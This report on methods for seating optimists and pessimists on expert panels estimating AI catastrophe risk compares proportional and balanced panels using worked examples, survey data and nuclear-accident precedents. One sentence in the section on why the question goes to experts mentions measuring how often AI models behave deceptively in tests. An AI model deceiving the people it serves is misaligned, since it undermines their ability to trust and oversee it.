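# Proportional or balanced: how to seat optimists and pessimists on expert panels about AI risk

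## What has to be decided when a panel on AI risk is seated

Expert elicitation is a structured procedure for obtaining probabilities from experts when data cannot settle a question. Analysts have applied it to nuclear accidents, volcanoes, climate change and the cost of new reactors, and more recently to the chance that artificial intelligence (AI) will cause a catastrophe. Experts on AI disagree about that chance by a factor of a hundred or more, so a panel's estimate depends on who sits on it. Conveners have no settled rule for choosing members. They can match the distribution of views in the field, invite the rival groups in equal numbers, or use another principle, and each method can produce a different estimate from the same population of experts.

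An elicitation takes more work than a poll. Morgan, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, has run elicitation interviews on climate and energy since the 1990s. His paper *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation* illustrates the method with a colleague who has to estimate his drive to the airport. The colleague first gives 45 minutes as the longest the drive could take. When Morgan asks whether it has ever taken longer, the colleague remembers a 60-minute trip and a missed flight, and raises his maximum to 65. Morgan then asks for the minimum and for the probabilities of various times in between. He leaves the best estimate until last because people who start with one tend to stay too close to it. He insists on numbers because words are too imprecise. When members of a committee that advises the US Environmental Protection Agency put numbers on "likely", the lowest probability they would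 accept varied across four orders of magnitude.

Studies of AI often question experts in groups. In a Delphi study, the panellists answer anonymously, read one another's ratings and reasons, and answer again. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses a variant in which each expert first makes an estimate alone and writes down their reasons, the group discusses its disagreements, and each expert then gives a second estimate without having to agree with the others. In both formats, each answer is what Morgan calls a statement of an individual's belief, informed by the evidence that person has. The answers have to obey the laws of probability, but two competent people who have read the same papers can still give very different figures.

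### Why the question goes to experts

Cyber intrusions are common enough for analysts to collect statistics on them, but nobody has such a record for AI catastrophe. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) finds no historical precedents or close analogies for calibrating its probability. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, argues that the uncertainty comes more from ignorance than from randomness. Governments may have to act anyway. Environmental health has faced the same difficulty for longer, and *The use of expert elicitation in environmental health impact assessment* describes formal elicitation as one of the only options when policy cannot wait for conclusive evidence.

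*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-round Delphi study, run in late 2025, in which 272 experts assessed 24 kinds of AI risk. For 18 of the 24, the experts' mean probability of a catastrophic outcome within five years was at least 10%, assuming governments and companies carry on as they are. "Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than 100 billion dollars of damage. Saeri and colleagues add that these means summarise what experts believe and are not calibrated frequencies.

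There may be no experts on such a question. Morgan warns that people who know a topic cannot always predict outcomes, and that their ability to do so is more doubtful when outcomes depend on individual and social behaviour, as an AI catastrophe surely would. Roger Cooke and Louis Goossens of Delft University of Technology write in *TU Delft expert judgment data base* (2008) that a problem suits expert judgment if relevant theories and measurements exist but nobody can in practice measure the quantity itself. The toxicity of a substance for humans qualifies, since toxicologists have measurements from other species, but the proclivities of a god do not. AI catastrophe falls between those examples. Researchers can measure how often a model behaves deceptively in a test, and Lohn cites such a measurement, but they know much less about when deception would arise outside the test or how a society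 would respond to it.

### Optimists, pessimists and camps

In this report, an optimist is an expert who gives AI catastrophe a low probability, and a pessimist is one who gives it a high probability. Some studies use "skeptical" and "concerned" instead. The labels describe an expert's answer to a stated question, not their temperament. An engineer who puts the chance of extinction by 2100 at one in a thousand is an optimist, even if gloomy by nature, and one who puts it at one in five is a pessimist.

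The organiser has to state the question exactly, because the same person can be an optimist about one event and a pessimist about another. Someone may think human extinction very unlikely and still expect an AI-related loss of 100 billion dollars within five years. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points out that many published estimates come without a time frame, and that "doom" can mean extinction, permanent disempowerment or a wider class of existential catastrophe. An organiser who sorts experts by their public statements may be sorting them partly by how they define "doom".

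Definitions explain only part of the disagreement. *Why They Disagree*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, sorts the differences between "doomers" and "boomers" into definitional, factual, causal and moral premises. Field (2025) surveyed AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* and found that those least familiar with AI safety concepts were also the least concerned about catastrophe. Field contrasts the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who gives a 99% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI, with the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who puts the chance at effectively zero.

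A camp is a group of experts whose estimates lie close together and far from those of a rival group. *The Economics of p(doom)* reports that Field identifies two camps among AI experts, one that regards AI as a controllable tool and one that sees it as an uncontrollable agent. The Forecasting Research Institute, which brought together members of two opposed groups, recorded probabilities of 20% and 0.12% for an existential catastrophe by 2100. Dividing experts into two camps is a simplification, however. *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists estimates of 10–20%, 46% and 50% from well-known researchers, and it is not obvious which camp an organiser should put these researchers in.

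### A field of eighty and twenty

In a hypothetical field of 100 experts, all answer the same question about the same event and date. Eighty give a probability of 1% and twenty give 20%. A study has room for ten of them.

If they want a proportional panel, one whose camps have the same shares as in the field, they invite eight optimists and two pessimists. The simple average of the ten answers is

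(8 × 1% + 2 × 20%) / 10 = 4.8%.

If they want a balanced panel, one that seats each camp in equal numbers whatever its share of the field, they invite five of each, and the average becomes

(5 × 1% + 5 × 20%) / 10 = 10.5%.

The result has more than doubled even though no expert has changed an answer. This difference can matter to a regulator. Saeri and colleagues write that many risk-governance frameworks would treat a 10% probability of catastrophe over five years as intolerable, and that it would probably trigger mandatory mitigation. If the invented question had the same five-year horizon, the balanced panel's result would be just above 10% and the proportional panel's would be below 5%.

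### Seats, weights and pooling

The organisers made three decisions to arrive at either average, and it is easy to mistake them for one.

The organisers of a panel have to decide who gets a seat and how much weight each panellist's answer carries in the pooled result. Using a simple average is a decision about weight, because it gives each of ten panellists a tenth of the total. The organisers can seat the two camps equally without weighting them equally. For example, they could seat five optimists and five pessimists, so that each side has enough people to argue its case, and then give each optimist a weight of 16% and each pessimist 4%. The camps would then carry 80% and 20% of the total, matching their shares of the field, and the average would return to 4.8%.

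Real studies also separate having a seat from having weight. In the Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues, experts rated the severity and likelihood only of risks within their own expertise, so a panelist had no weight on the other risks. Cooke and Goossens quote US Nuclear Regulatory Commission guidance on earthquake hazard that considers a panel of five with one outlier. It suggests that, to represent the whole expert community, the proper weight for the outlier's position might be 1/100 rather than 1/5. The outlier keeps the seat and can try to persuade the others, while the weight reflects how rare the position is in that community.

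The remaining decision is whether to pool the answers, which means combining the experts' probabilities into one by a fixed rule. The averages above come from the linear pool, the weighted arithmetic mean of those probabilities, but other rules can give different results. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, for instance, takes the median of the first-round estimates to limit the effect of outliers. Morgan generally prefers not to pool. He argues that if experts rely on very different models of how the world works, the combined distribution may not adequately represent anyone's judgment. The example supports his point, since no one in the field of 100 believes either 4.8% or 10.5%. Without pooling, the choice between eight-and-two and five-and-five matters much less, because either panel would report that some experts say 1% and some say 20%, and only the number of people behind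 each answer would differ.

### Three goals for an expert study

The right combination of seats and weights depends on the purpose of the study. Cooke and Goossens, who reviewed 45 expert panels, hold that experts come to agree through the scientific method, so an elicitation cannot replace that method and should not aim to make them agree. They distinguish three other goals, which they call census, political consensus and rational consensus.

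A census measures how views are distributed across an expert community. It requires a proportional panel, or another panel weighted to correct for its composition, as in the commission's advice on the outlier. In the example, the pessimists must have a fifth of the influence, whether they hold two seats or five. The organisers also need to know each group's share of the field, so they must first decide who belongs to the field.

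Political consensus gives experts weight according to the interests or stakeholders they represent. In practice, Cooke and Goossens write, this means an equal number of experts from each stakeholder group, all with equal weight. They report that this reasoning guided the choice of panels for a joint European and American study of the consequences of nuclear accidents. It supports seating five optimists and five pessimists on an AI panel only if organisers treat the two positions themselves as parties with a claim to equal representation. Stakeholder groups share an interest, not necessarily a view of how likely catastrophe is, and an AI company may employ both optimists and pessimists. A panel with equal numbers from industry, government and universities could therefore be lopsided on the probability of catastrophe.

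Rational consensus is an agreement about method. The parties accept a procedure for turning the experts' answers into a result before they know what the result will be. They need not adopt that result as their own belief, but anyone who rejects it afterwards has to show that the procedure violated some condition of scientific method that nobody had mentioned before. Disliking the number is not enough. Cooke and Goossens set four conditions for the procedure:

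- Competent reviewers must be able to inspect the data and reproduce the results.
- The analysts must subject the experts' assessments to empirical quality control.
- The method of combination must encourage experts to state their true opinions.
- Nobody may prejudge an expert before processing the assessments.

Cooke's own procedure, the "classical model", controls quality with seed variables, which are quantities from the experts' field whose true values the analyst knows or will learn. For each one, an expert gives a low, a middle and a high value, which the true value should have a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. If the expert is accurate, about 5% of the true values should fall below the low values, 45% in each of the two middle intervals and 5% above the high values. A calibration score measures how well the expert's record fits this pattern, and an information score is higher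 for narrower ranges. The product of the two scores determines the expert's weight in a linear pool, and an expert whose calibration score is below a cut-off gets no weight.

The organisers of a panel of this kind seat people for their expertise, with no quota for either camp, and weight each person's estimate by their performance on the seed variables. In the example, the pooled figure could be anywhere from 1% to 20%, depending on who did well.

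Suitable seed variables are hard to find for AI risk. Organisers could ask experts to predict next year's test scores or the number of security incidents, but an expert who forecasts these well may have no special insight into extinction by 2100. Cooke and Goossens consider the key question to be whether performance on the seed variables is relevant to the variables of interest. Where suitable seeds do not exist, they advise the analyst to use one of the other goals. Organisers who doubt the seeds are then left with census and political consensus, and have to choose between eight-and-two and five-and-five on other grounds.

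Morgan wants to learn the range of responsible judgments in a field, a purpose that does not quite match any of the three. He therefore selects experts to cover all the major perspectives and does not try to build a statistically representative sample. This requires at least one capable person from each perspective but does not specify how many each should have.

These different purposes lead to four positions on how to seat an AI risk panel. The first is a proportional panel, which gives each camp the same share of seats as it has of the field. The second is a balanced panel, which gives the camps equal numbers of seats whatever their size in the field. The third follows seismic hazard practice, where a study must cover the technically defensible interpretations of the evidence, meaning those that survive documented technical challenge, and does not use a head count to choose them. The fourth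 is to report each camp's answer separately, without combining them.

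## The case for a panel that reflects the field

A proportional panel of eight optimists and two pessimists gives 4.8%, the same average an organiser would get by questioning all 100 experts in the invented field. This result estimates the average opinion in the field, and anyone can check it by questioning more people. The balanced panel's 10.5% is the midpoint between the two camps' averages, and it would stay at 10.5% if pessimists made up a fiftieth of the field instead of a fifth. The 1997 American guidance on earthquake hazard, which suggested a weight of 1/100 for an outlier, also treated a panel as a sample of its expert community.

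Proportional seating also leaves organisers little room to choose the answer. Once they have decided who belongs to the field and measured opinion in it, each side's share of the seats is set. The organiser of a balanced panel still has to decide how many camps there are. Suppose that forty of the eighty optimists trust current safety methods, while the rest think dangerous AI is a long way off. If the organiser treats these as separate camps and gives each of the three camps three seats on a panel of nine, the panel's average estimate is 7.3% instead of 10.5%, even though nobody has changed their estimate. The same decision has no effect on a proportional panel, because the two groups of optimists together still hold eight seats in ten.

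The remaining argument is about fairness between experts. With five seats for each camp, the balanced panel has one seat for every four pessimists in the field and one for every sixteen optimists, so a pessimist counts four times as much as an optimist. In a field split 95 to 5, each expert in the minority would count nineteen times as much as one in the majority. Defenders of proportional panels argue that organisers who publish a figure as "expert opinion" should not count some experts several times over, and should avoid false balance, the presentation of two views as evenly matched when expert opinion strongly favours one. They can hold this position without believing that the majority is right.

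### Opinion quotas in citizens' assemblies

Organisers of citizens' assemblies already seat people by opinion. Climate Assembly UK, which met in 2020 to discuss how the country should reach net zero emissions, chose its members by a civic lottery. From November 2019 the organisers sent letters to 30,000 addresses. They picked 80% of these at random from the whole country and 20% from the most deprived areas, where they expected fewer replies. More than 1,500 people confirmed that they were available, according to IEMA's *Citizens assemble*. A computer then selected 110 of them at random within quotas for age, gender, education, ethnicity, region, urban or rural home, and attitude to climate change. The last quota worked out as follows:

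| Concern about climate change | Members selected | Members under exact proportion | Share of UK population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very concerned | 54 | 57.0 | 51.8% |
| Fairly concerned | 36 | 36.5 | 33.2% |
| Not very concerned | 16 | 10.2 | 9.3% |
| Not at all concerned | 3 | 5.6 | 5.1% |
| Other | 1 | 0.7 | 0.6% |

The match is close but not exact, partly by design. The organisers selected 105 people to mirror the population and added five more from groups that were very small or likely to drop out, because one member's illness could leave a tiny group with almost no representation. People who were "not very" or "not at all" concerned received 19 places, about three more than their share. But the whole surplus went to those who were "not very" concerned. Those who were "not at all" concerned had three members, fewer than the five or six that exact proportion would have given them.

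The Citizens' Assembly on Brexit, which met over two weekends in September 2017, selected members using their past votes instead of their attitudes. The polling company ICM approached 5,000 people through a survey. Just over half were willing to take part and more than a thousand could attend both weekends, according to OIDP, an international observatory on participatory democracy. From this pool the organisers chose 50 members at random, within quotas that included their vote in the 2016 referendum. The Electoral Reform Society's *Citizens’ Assembly finds UK voters want ‘soft Brexit’* (2017) lists 25 Leave voters, 22 Remain voters and 3 people who had not voted. Leave voters made up 53% of the members who had voted, compared with about 52% in the referendum. Non-voters made up a smaller share of the assembly than of the population.

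The members of the Brexit assembly, who reached its decisions, mirrored the electorate, but the organisers brought in speakers from both sides. The official summary, Involve's *Citizens’ Assembly on Brexit*, describes balanced briefing papers that a mixed advisory board had vetted. According to the Electoral Reform Society, the members heard from Graham Brady, a prominent Leave supporter, and Kate Green, who strongly supported staying in the Single Market.

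Organisers of an expert panel could copy the method by first measuring opinion in the population and then filling the seats to match. They would have less information than the organisers in the United Kingdom, who could tell who was a resident and already had the referendum result. Citizens also have an equal claim to a say in their country's decisions, whereas experts get their seats for their specialist knowledge, and some have more of it than others.

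### How views on AI catastrophe are distributed

The Expert Survey on Progress in AI, run by the research organisation AI Impacts, is the nearest thing to a referendum result for AI. It took place in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports that nearly all the questions in that year's round were the same as in the two earlier ones, so the answers can show how opinion has moved.

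*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. Each participant received one of three questions on extinction. The most general asked for the probability that "future AI advances" will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", with no time limit. Another added a limit of 100 years, and the third asked about such an outcome caused by humans' inability to control advanced AI systems. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the general question drew 1,321 answers, with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. About 40% of the researchers gave a probability of at least 10%.

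Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* recalls that headlines in January 2024 repeated the claim that researchers see a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. That figure was the median. The mean was three times as high because a minority gave very large probabilities. Organisers who seat a proportional panel and take a simple average are estimating the mean, so they should expect a figure well above the one in the headlines. They have to decide in advance whether "what the field thinks" means the median or the mean.

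AI Impacts ran the next round in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report on the results, the team sent invitations to 19,874 email addresses of researchers who had published in 2023 at the NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI or IJCAI conferences or in the journal JMLR. The team received 2,052 responses (10%) and analysed 1,580 after removing people invited by mistake. On the general question, the median had doubled to 10%, while the mean had risen only slightly, to 18.3%. Across all three versions, the mean of the 1,489 answers was 18.2%. About 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, and 26% at least 25%.

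The answers are spread widely rather than clustered in two camps. Hanania points out in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that a quarter of the respondents answered 1% or less and another quarter 25% or more, with the other half in between. A proportional panel could reflect this spread by dividing the answers into bands. Of ten seats, five would go to researchers below 10%, two to those from 10% up to 25%, and three to those at 25% or above. The 2023 survey would have given the lowest band six seats. A panel meeting now would have to rely on answers that are almost two years old and predate a good deal of progress in AI.

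The low response rate is a more serious weakness. Nine in ten of the researchers invited in December 2024 did not answer, and they may think differently from those who did. In a comment on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano considered a hypothetical case in which researchers who worry about the risk were three times as likely to reply as the others. The 40% who gave at least 10% in 2023 would then represent only about 20% of the field. On the same assumption, the 51% of December 2024 would fall to about 26%, and the number of seats for people at 10% or above would drop from five to two or three. In 2023 the survey team compared the response rates of different groups of researchers and found most of them similar, which makes a gross distortion less likely. But nobody can compare response rates by opinion, because the opinions of those who did not reply are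 unknown.

The Forecasting Research Institute studies a different population through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). The institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes a three-year survey of top AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with an outstanding record of accurate forecasts. The experts include AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists, according to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, which covers the eighth round of questions, from April and May 2026. In these descriptions, the institute defines the panel by profession, standing and forecasting record and lists no quota for optimists or pessimists. The ratio between them depends on who meets the criteria and agrees to take part.

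LEAP's early results show how much the choice of people matters. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) attributes about half of the variation in the experts' forecasts to disagreement between experts and the rest to each expert's uncertainty about their own answer. The vast majority of the forecasts also fell far short of AI company leaders' predictions of imminent superintelligence, so a panel of those leaders would have given a very different picture.

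In late spring 2026 the institute's LEAP survey asked about an AI-caused catastrophe that kills at least 10% of the world's population. A Bloomberg article, published in Greek on insider.gr, treats the institute's polls as the best available attempt to answer whether AI will kill everyone, and sums up the answer as "probably not", with odds that remain worryingly high. AI Impacts asks about a different event from LEAP. A disaster that killed a tenth of humanity and left the rest in control would count for LEAP but not for AI Impacts, and a permanent loss of human control without mass death would count only for AI Impacts. Organisers therefore cannot use the shares from one survey to seat a panel on the other's question.

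A proportional panel measures the share of experts who hold a view, which is different from the probability that the view is correct. One LEAP question led to confusion between the two. It asked panelists what percentage of LEAP's members would choose slow, moderate or rapid progress as the best description of AI at the end of 2030. According to a reader's comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, the institute first reported the answers as the probabilities of the three scenarios, then revised its report after critics objected. A person who thinks rapid progress is 60% likely might expect nearly all members to choose it if it happens and almost none if it does not.

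### Who belongs to the field

A proportional panel requires a decision about who belongs to the field, and there is no agreed definition for AI. AI Impacts counted researchers who had published at one of six venues. As Portfolio notes, this probably leaves too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which have published less and less at those venues. An organiser who considers these people the best informed might want to add them, but it is hard to select them without also choosing the panel's balance of views. For example, Palisade Research, a non-profit, has published interviews with twelve current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. One of them put the chance of human extinction at about half and another at at least 10%. According to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, Palisade acknowledges that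 the group is not representative, because it approached people through its own contacts and members of safety teams are over-represented.

The field could also be defined by knowledge of AI safety. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, the survey that linked unfamiliarity with AI safety to low concern, also found that many AI experts who are highly skilled in machine learning have had little exposure to the central concepts of AI safety. AI Impacts invited researchers for their publications in machine learning and did not require familiarity with those concepts. Together, the two surveys imply that a field limited to people who know the safety literature would contain a larger share of pessimists.

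The invented field shows how large the effect could be. Suppose that 50 of its 100 experts know the safety literature, including 18 of the 20 pessimists. If all 100 count, pessimists make up 20% of the field and the average estimate is 4.8%. If only those 50 count, pessimists make up 36% and the average is 7.8%. A defender of the narrow boundary would argue that people should understand a risk before estimating it. A critic would argue that people often study AI safety because they are already worried, so a test of familiarity partly selects for concern. A survey that measures familiarity and concern at the same time cannot establish which came first.

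Self-selection can move the figures much further than this. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* put an adapted version of the general AI Impacts question to the audience of an event at Harvard University. Before the event, the mean answer was 50.5%, against 16.2% among the AI researchers of 2023. The paper attributes the gap partly to who chose to attend, and partly to a change in the wording, multiple-choice answers and more than two years of progress in AI. This audience does not represent the field of AI experts, but an organiser who appeals for volunteers, or invites experts who already attend meetings about AI risk, lets the same kind of self-selection determine the panel's mix of views.

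The other available surveys don't settle the matter either. Saeri and colleagues counted a large enough financial loss as a catastrophe, so organisers cannot compare their probabilities with those for extinction. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* describes a survey of 103 researchers that the publication Cybernews conducted in October 2026. The survey was also open to researchers who had written preprints, papers that have not been through peer review. About 30% found it very plausible that a self-improving AI system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and 8% did not find it plausible at all. Because respondents rated plausibility, not probability, organisers could not use the results to set quotas for people who say 1% or 20%.

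Advocates of proportional panels can reply that organisers should state their sampling frame, the list or rule from which they draw names, before they know which answer it favours. "Everyone who published at one of these six venues in 2023" is open to criticism, but anyone can apply it and get the same list. Organisers can also report the result for a second frame. In the example, they would give 4.8% for all researchers and 7.8% for those who know the safety literature, so readers could see how much the result depended on the boundary. Stating the frame first stops organisers from changing the boundary to suit a result, but it cannot show that the boundary was right, and an organiser who has read earlier surveys can guess which frame will produce the higher number. The climate researcher David Keith had wider doubts about whether experts can form a representative sample at all.

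Organisers also need to state which opinion they are measuring. In the December 2024 survey, 34% of respondents said faster AI progress would make them most optimistic about the next five years, and 34% said slower progress would. A panel that matches the field on the probability of catastrophe could still be lopsided on this question. Portfolio also mentions a study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern when they answered in their own words. This is compatible with the AI Impacts results, since a researcher can give extinction a 10% chance and still worry more about something else.

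### Ten seats for a large field

Even with a perfect list of the field, ten names from a hat may not resemble it. If a large field is split 80 to 20, each draw has an 80% chance of producing an optimist, and the chance that all ten draws do so is 0.8 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 11%. The number of pessimists on such a panel, and the average it would produce if optimists answer 1% and pessimists 20%, vary as follows:

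| Pessimists among ten | Chance of this panel | Average of the ten answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11% | 1.0% |
| 1 | 27% | 2.9% |
| 2 | 30% | 4.8% |
| 3 | 20% | 6.7% |
| 4 or more | 12% | 8.6% or more |

Random selection is a fair procedure, but the public sees only the resulting panel, which has the correct ratio less than a third of the time. About one panel in eight would give an average risk estimate of 8.6% or more, close to the balanced panel's 10.5%, and one in nine would report 1% with no sign that a fifth of the field disagrees.

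The smaller the minority, the more likely a random panel is to leave it out. If 5% of a field are pessimists, a randomly chosen panel of ten will include none of them about 60% of the time. To bring that chance below 5%, organisers would need a panel of 59. That is feasible for an online survey, but hardly for a study that interviews each expert at length or expects them to argue with one another.

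Quotas deal with most of this. Organisers can find out what candidates think before the draw, as Climate Assembly UK did, and then select at random within each group, so that two of the ten seats always go to pessimists. However, this gives candidates who want a seat a reason to misreport their views. Quotas also cannot match every split exactly. In the field split 95 to 5, pessimists are entitled to half a seat in ten, so they must have either none or twice their share. Weighting the answers can correct this. If the organisers seat one pessimist and nine optimists, and give the pessimist's answer 5% of the total weight, the average is about 1.95%, the same as the field's. Without the weighting it would be 2.9%, and without the pessimist 1%.

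Organisers can also divide the work between a large survey and a small panel. The survey establishes how common each view is, which needs many people but only a few minutes from each. The panel's ten members have time to examine the evidence, question one another and revise their estimates. The organisers weight each group on the panel by its share of the survey, and keep that weight fixed even if a member of the group changes their mind. This estimates what the field would think if all its members had gone through the same discussion. The estimate is reliable only if the panelists respond to arguments as other members of their group would. When two pessimists represent a fifth of the field, one unusually stubborn or persuadable person can change the final figure substantially.

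## The case for equal numbers from each camp

Supporters of a balanced panel usually want to know why some experts say 1% and others say 20%, and what evidence would change either group's mind. A minister can't learn this from an average of 4.8%. The two camps in the invented field might disagree about how fast AI will improve, how hard it will be to control, or how well governments will respond. Each possibility calls for different research and for watching different warning signs.

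When a panel is meant to weigh arguments, the experts' reasons matter more than how many people hold them, and an argument gets no stronger when an eighth person repeats it. On a panel of eight optimists and two pessimists, the optimists can divide the work of checking figures and answering objections, while the pessimists' case is limited to what two people know. If neither of them has ever tested a model for deception, the panel may dismiss an argument that a third pessimist could have defended.

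Seating equal numbers from each camp also gives the most precise estimate of the difference between their views. Researchers who compare two treatments usually give each one to the same number of patients for the same reason. If individual answers vary by the same amount in both camps, with variance *s*², the variance of the difference between the camps' averages is *s*²(1/*a* + 1/*b*), where *a* and *b* are the numbers of seats. On a panel of ten, this is 0.4*s*² with five seats each and 0.625*s*², about 56% higher, with eight seats for one camp and two for the other.

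Equal numbers also allow the most conversations between optimists and pessimists. A panel with five of each contains 25 optimist-pessimist pairs, while a panel of eight optimists and two pessimists contains 16. If each of those 16 pairs met once, each pessimist would attend eight meetings and each optimist two.

A lone pessimist is in an even worse position, because the other nine members can treat them as an eccentric. Organisers can correct the average by adjusting the weights afterwards, but they cannot undo the imbalance's effect on the discussion.

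### How the mix of a group affects its discussion

Psychologists and political scientists have studied how people behave when they are outnumbered or talk only to those who agree with them. The best-known experiment is Solomon Asch's, described in *Opinions and Social Pressure* (1955). Asch seated one volunteer among people he had secretly instructed, and asked everyone to say aloud which of three lines was as long as a fourth. People working alone chose the wrong line less than 1% of the time. When all the others gave the same wrong answer, the volunteers agreed with them 36.8% of the time. When one other person answered correctly, the volunteers made only a quarter as many errors. If that person joined the majority partway through, errors rose almost to their original level.

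Unlike Asch's volunteers, experts on AI have no obvious right answer to rely on, and their reputations may make them harder to sway. Collecting estimates anonymously, as Delphi studies do, also removes much of the pressure to conform. Asch's result is most relevant to panels that meet face to face, where it supports giving the minority a second seat, and perhaps a third in case one member drops out or changes sides. It does not support equal numbers, because a panel of eight optimists and two pessimists already gives each pessimist an ally.

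David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie studied groups with no dissenters for *What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (2007). They brought together 63 residents of two Colorado cities, liberal Boulder and conservative Colorado Springs. Five groups in each city discussed a climate treaty, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. Members recorded their opinions privately before and after the discussions. The Boulder residents became more liberal on all three issues and the Colorado Springs residents more conservative. Opinions within the groups also became more alike.

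The Colorado result suggests that members of an all-optimist panel could become more optimistic as they discuss the evidence. About one in nine panels drawn at random from the invented field would be all optimists. Experts who spend weeks on technical evidence may be less susceptible to this shift than citizens who meet once to discuss questions of value. The experiment also had no politically mixed groups, so it cannot show how many dissenters would have been needed to stop the shift.

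Shi, Teplitskiy and colleagues come closest to testing balance itself in *The wisdom of polarized crowds* (2019). They analysed millions of edits to Wikipedia articles on politics, social issues and science, and inferred each editor's leaning from how much they contributed to conservative and liberal topics. Balanced teams of committed liberals and conservatives produced higher-quality articles than one-sided teams. The difference was clearest for political articles but also appeared in science. On the articles' discussion pages, these balanced teams had longer debates that focused more on substance than those of moderate teams.

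This is the best evidence of the three for equal numbers, but the study was observational. Editors choose what to work on, so articles that attract both sides may differ in other ways from those that attract only one. Wikipedia's editors can also hold one another to its rules on sources and neutral wording, so a panel would need a moderator or rules of its own. Finally, the study measured the quality of articles, which differs from the accuracy of a probability estimate.

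### The nuclear accident panels

The joint study of nuclear accidents that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the European Commission ran between 1990 and 2000 is a precedent for treating experts equally. Cooke and Kelly (2010), in *Climate Change Uncertainty Quantification*, call it a benchmark for analyzing uncertainty in large models of high risks, although Cooke worked on it himself. Each commission had a computer model of how radioactive material would spread from a damaged reactor, enter food and harm people. The commissions had few measurements for many of the inputs, so they turned to eight panels of six to ten experts, on subjects from the dispersion of the plume to late health effects.

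*Expert judgement for a probabilistic accident consequence uncertainty analysis* (Goossens, Harper and colleagues, 2000) describes how selection committees in the United States and Europe chose 68 experts from a long list of candidates, considering reputation, publications, diversity of background and "balance of viewpoints". The experts had six to ten weeks to prepare, using whatever models they liked. Most of the panels met again so that members could explain their approaches to one another without revealing any numbers. Each expert then gave a low, a middle and a high value for every quantity in a private session with two interviewers.

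The project that Goossens and Cooke describe in *Expert judgement elicitation on probabilistic accident consequence codes* gave every member of a panel the same weight, although its staff had also collected the data needed to weight experts by performance. Goossens and Cooke write that a main reason for equal weights was to keep different modelling perspectives in the combined result. Performance weighting can exclude an expert altogether, which can remove a whole way of modelling the problem. Supporters of a balanced AI panel can reason in the same way. Nobody has yet shown that one camp's approach to AI catastrophe predicts better than the other's, so the procedure should keep both.

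The drawback was a loss of precision. Goossens and colleagues report that the combined ranges were relatively wide because the experts differed so much. Five of the experts gave values from 0.01 to 0.5 for the fraction of strontium in soil that would be unavailable to plants after a year. For the factor that describes how deposited material returns to the air, the high end of the combined range was more than 10,000 times the low end.

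The project is a better precedent for equal weights than for equal seats. Cooke and Goossens describe equal stakeholder numbers, but two of the panels had nine members, so the numbers cannot have been exactly equal if there were two groups. Giving experts equal weight gives viewpoints equal weight only if each viewpoint has the same number of seats. The experts were also estimating physical quantities that were measurable in principle, and several panels could draw on data from Chernobyl or from atomic bomb survivors, while an AI panel has nothing comparable.

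### Eleven optimists and eleven pessimists

The Forecasting Research Institute assembled a balanced panel on AI risk in April and May 2023. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, March 2024) describes it as an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree try to represent each other's views fairly and agree on what evidence would change their minds. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025), a peer-reviewed account in the journal *Risk Analysis*, presents the study as an exploration of the method's limits.

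The panel had 22 members, eleven from each camp. The institute recruited the optimists, whom it calls "skeptics", from its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a forecasting contest in which neither side had persuaded the other. Each had put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% and had impressed the researchers or fellow contestants with their reasoning. Nine were superforecasters and two were experts in relevant fields. To find the pessimists, whom it calls "concerned" participants, the institute asked staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the study, and then searched more widely for AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject. It looked for people it expected to put the chance of an existential catastrophe above 10%.

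All 22 answered the question of whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. A catastrophe counted as existential only if humanity went extinct or collapsed so badly that annual world output stayed below a trillion dollars, or the population below a million people, for at least a million years.

Over eight weeks the participants argued on an online forum and had a one-to-one video call with someone from the other camp every two weeks. On each call they had to summarise the other person's view before looking for evidence that might resolve the disagreement. Moderators ran about 35 of these calls and stepped in on the forum a few times when the tone became combative. The institute asked for three to ten hours of work a week and paid by the hour. The median optimist spent 80 hours on the project and the median pessimist 31.

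The two camps' estimates at the start and the end were as follows:

| Chance of existential catastrophe by 2100 | Optimists, start | Optimists, end | Pessimists, start | Pessimists, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.10% | 0.12% | 25% | 20% |
| Mean | 0.54% | 0.46% | 28.4% | 23.8% |
| Lowest answer | 0.0000001% | 0.0001% | 4% | 2.4% |
| Highest answer | 3% | 2% | 65% | 55% |

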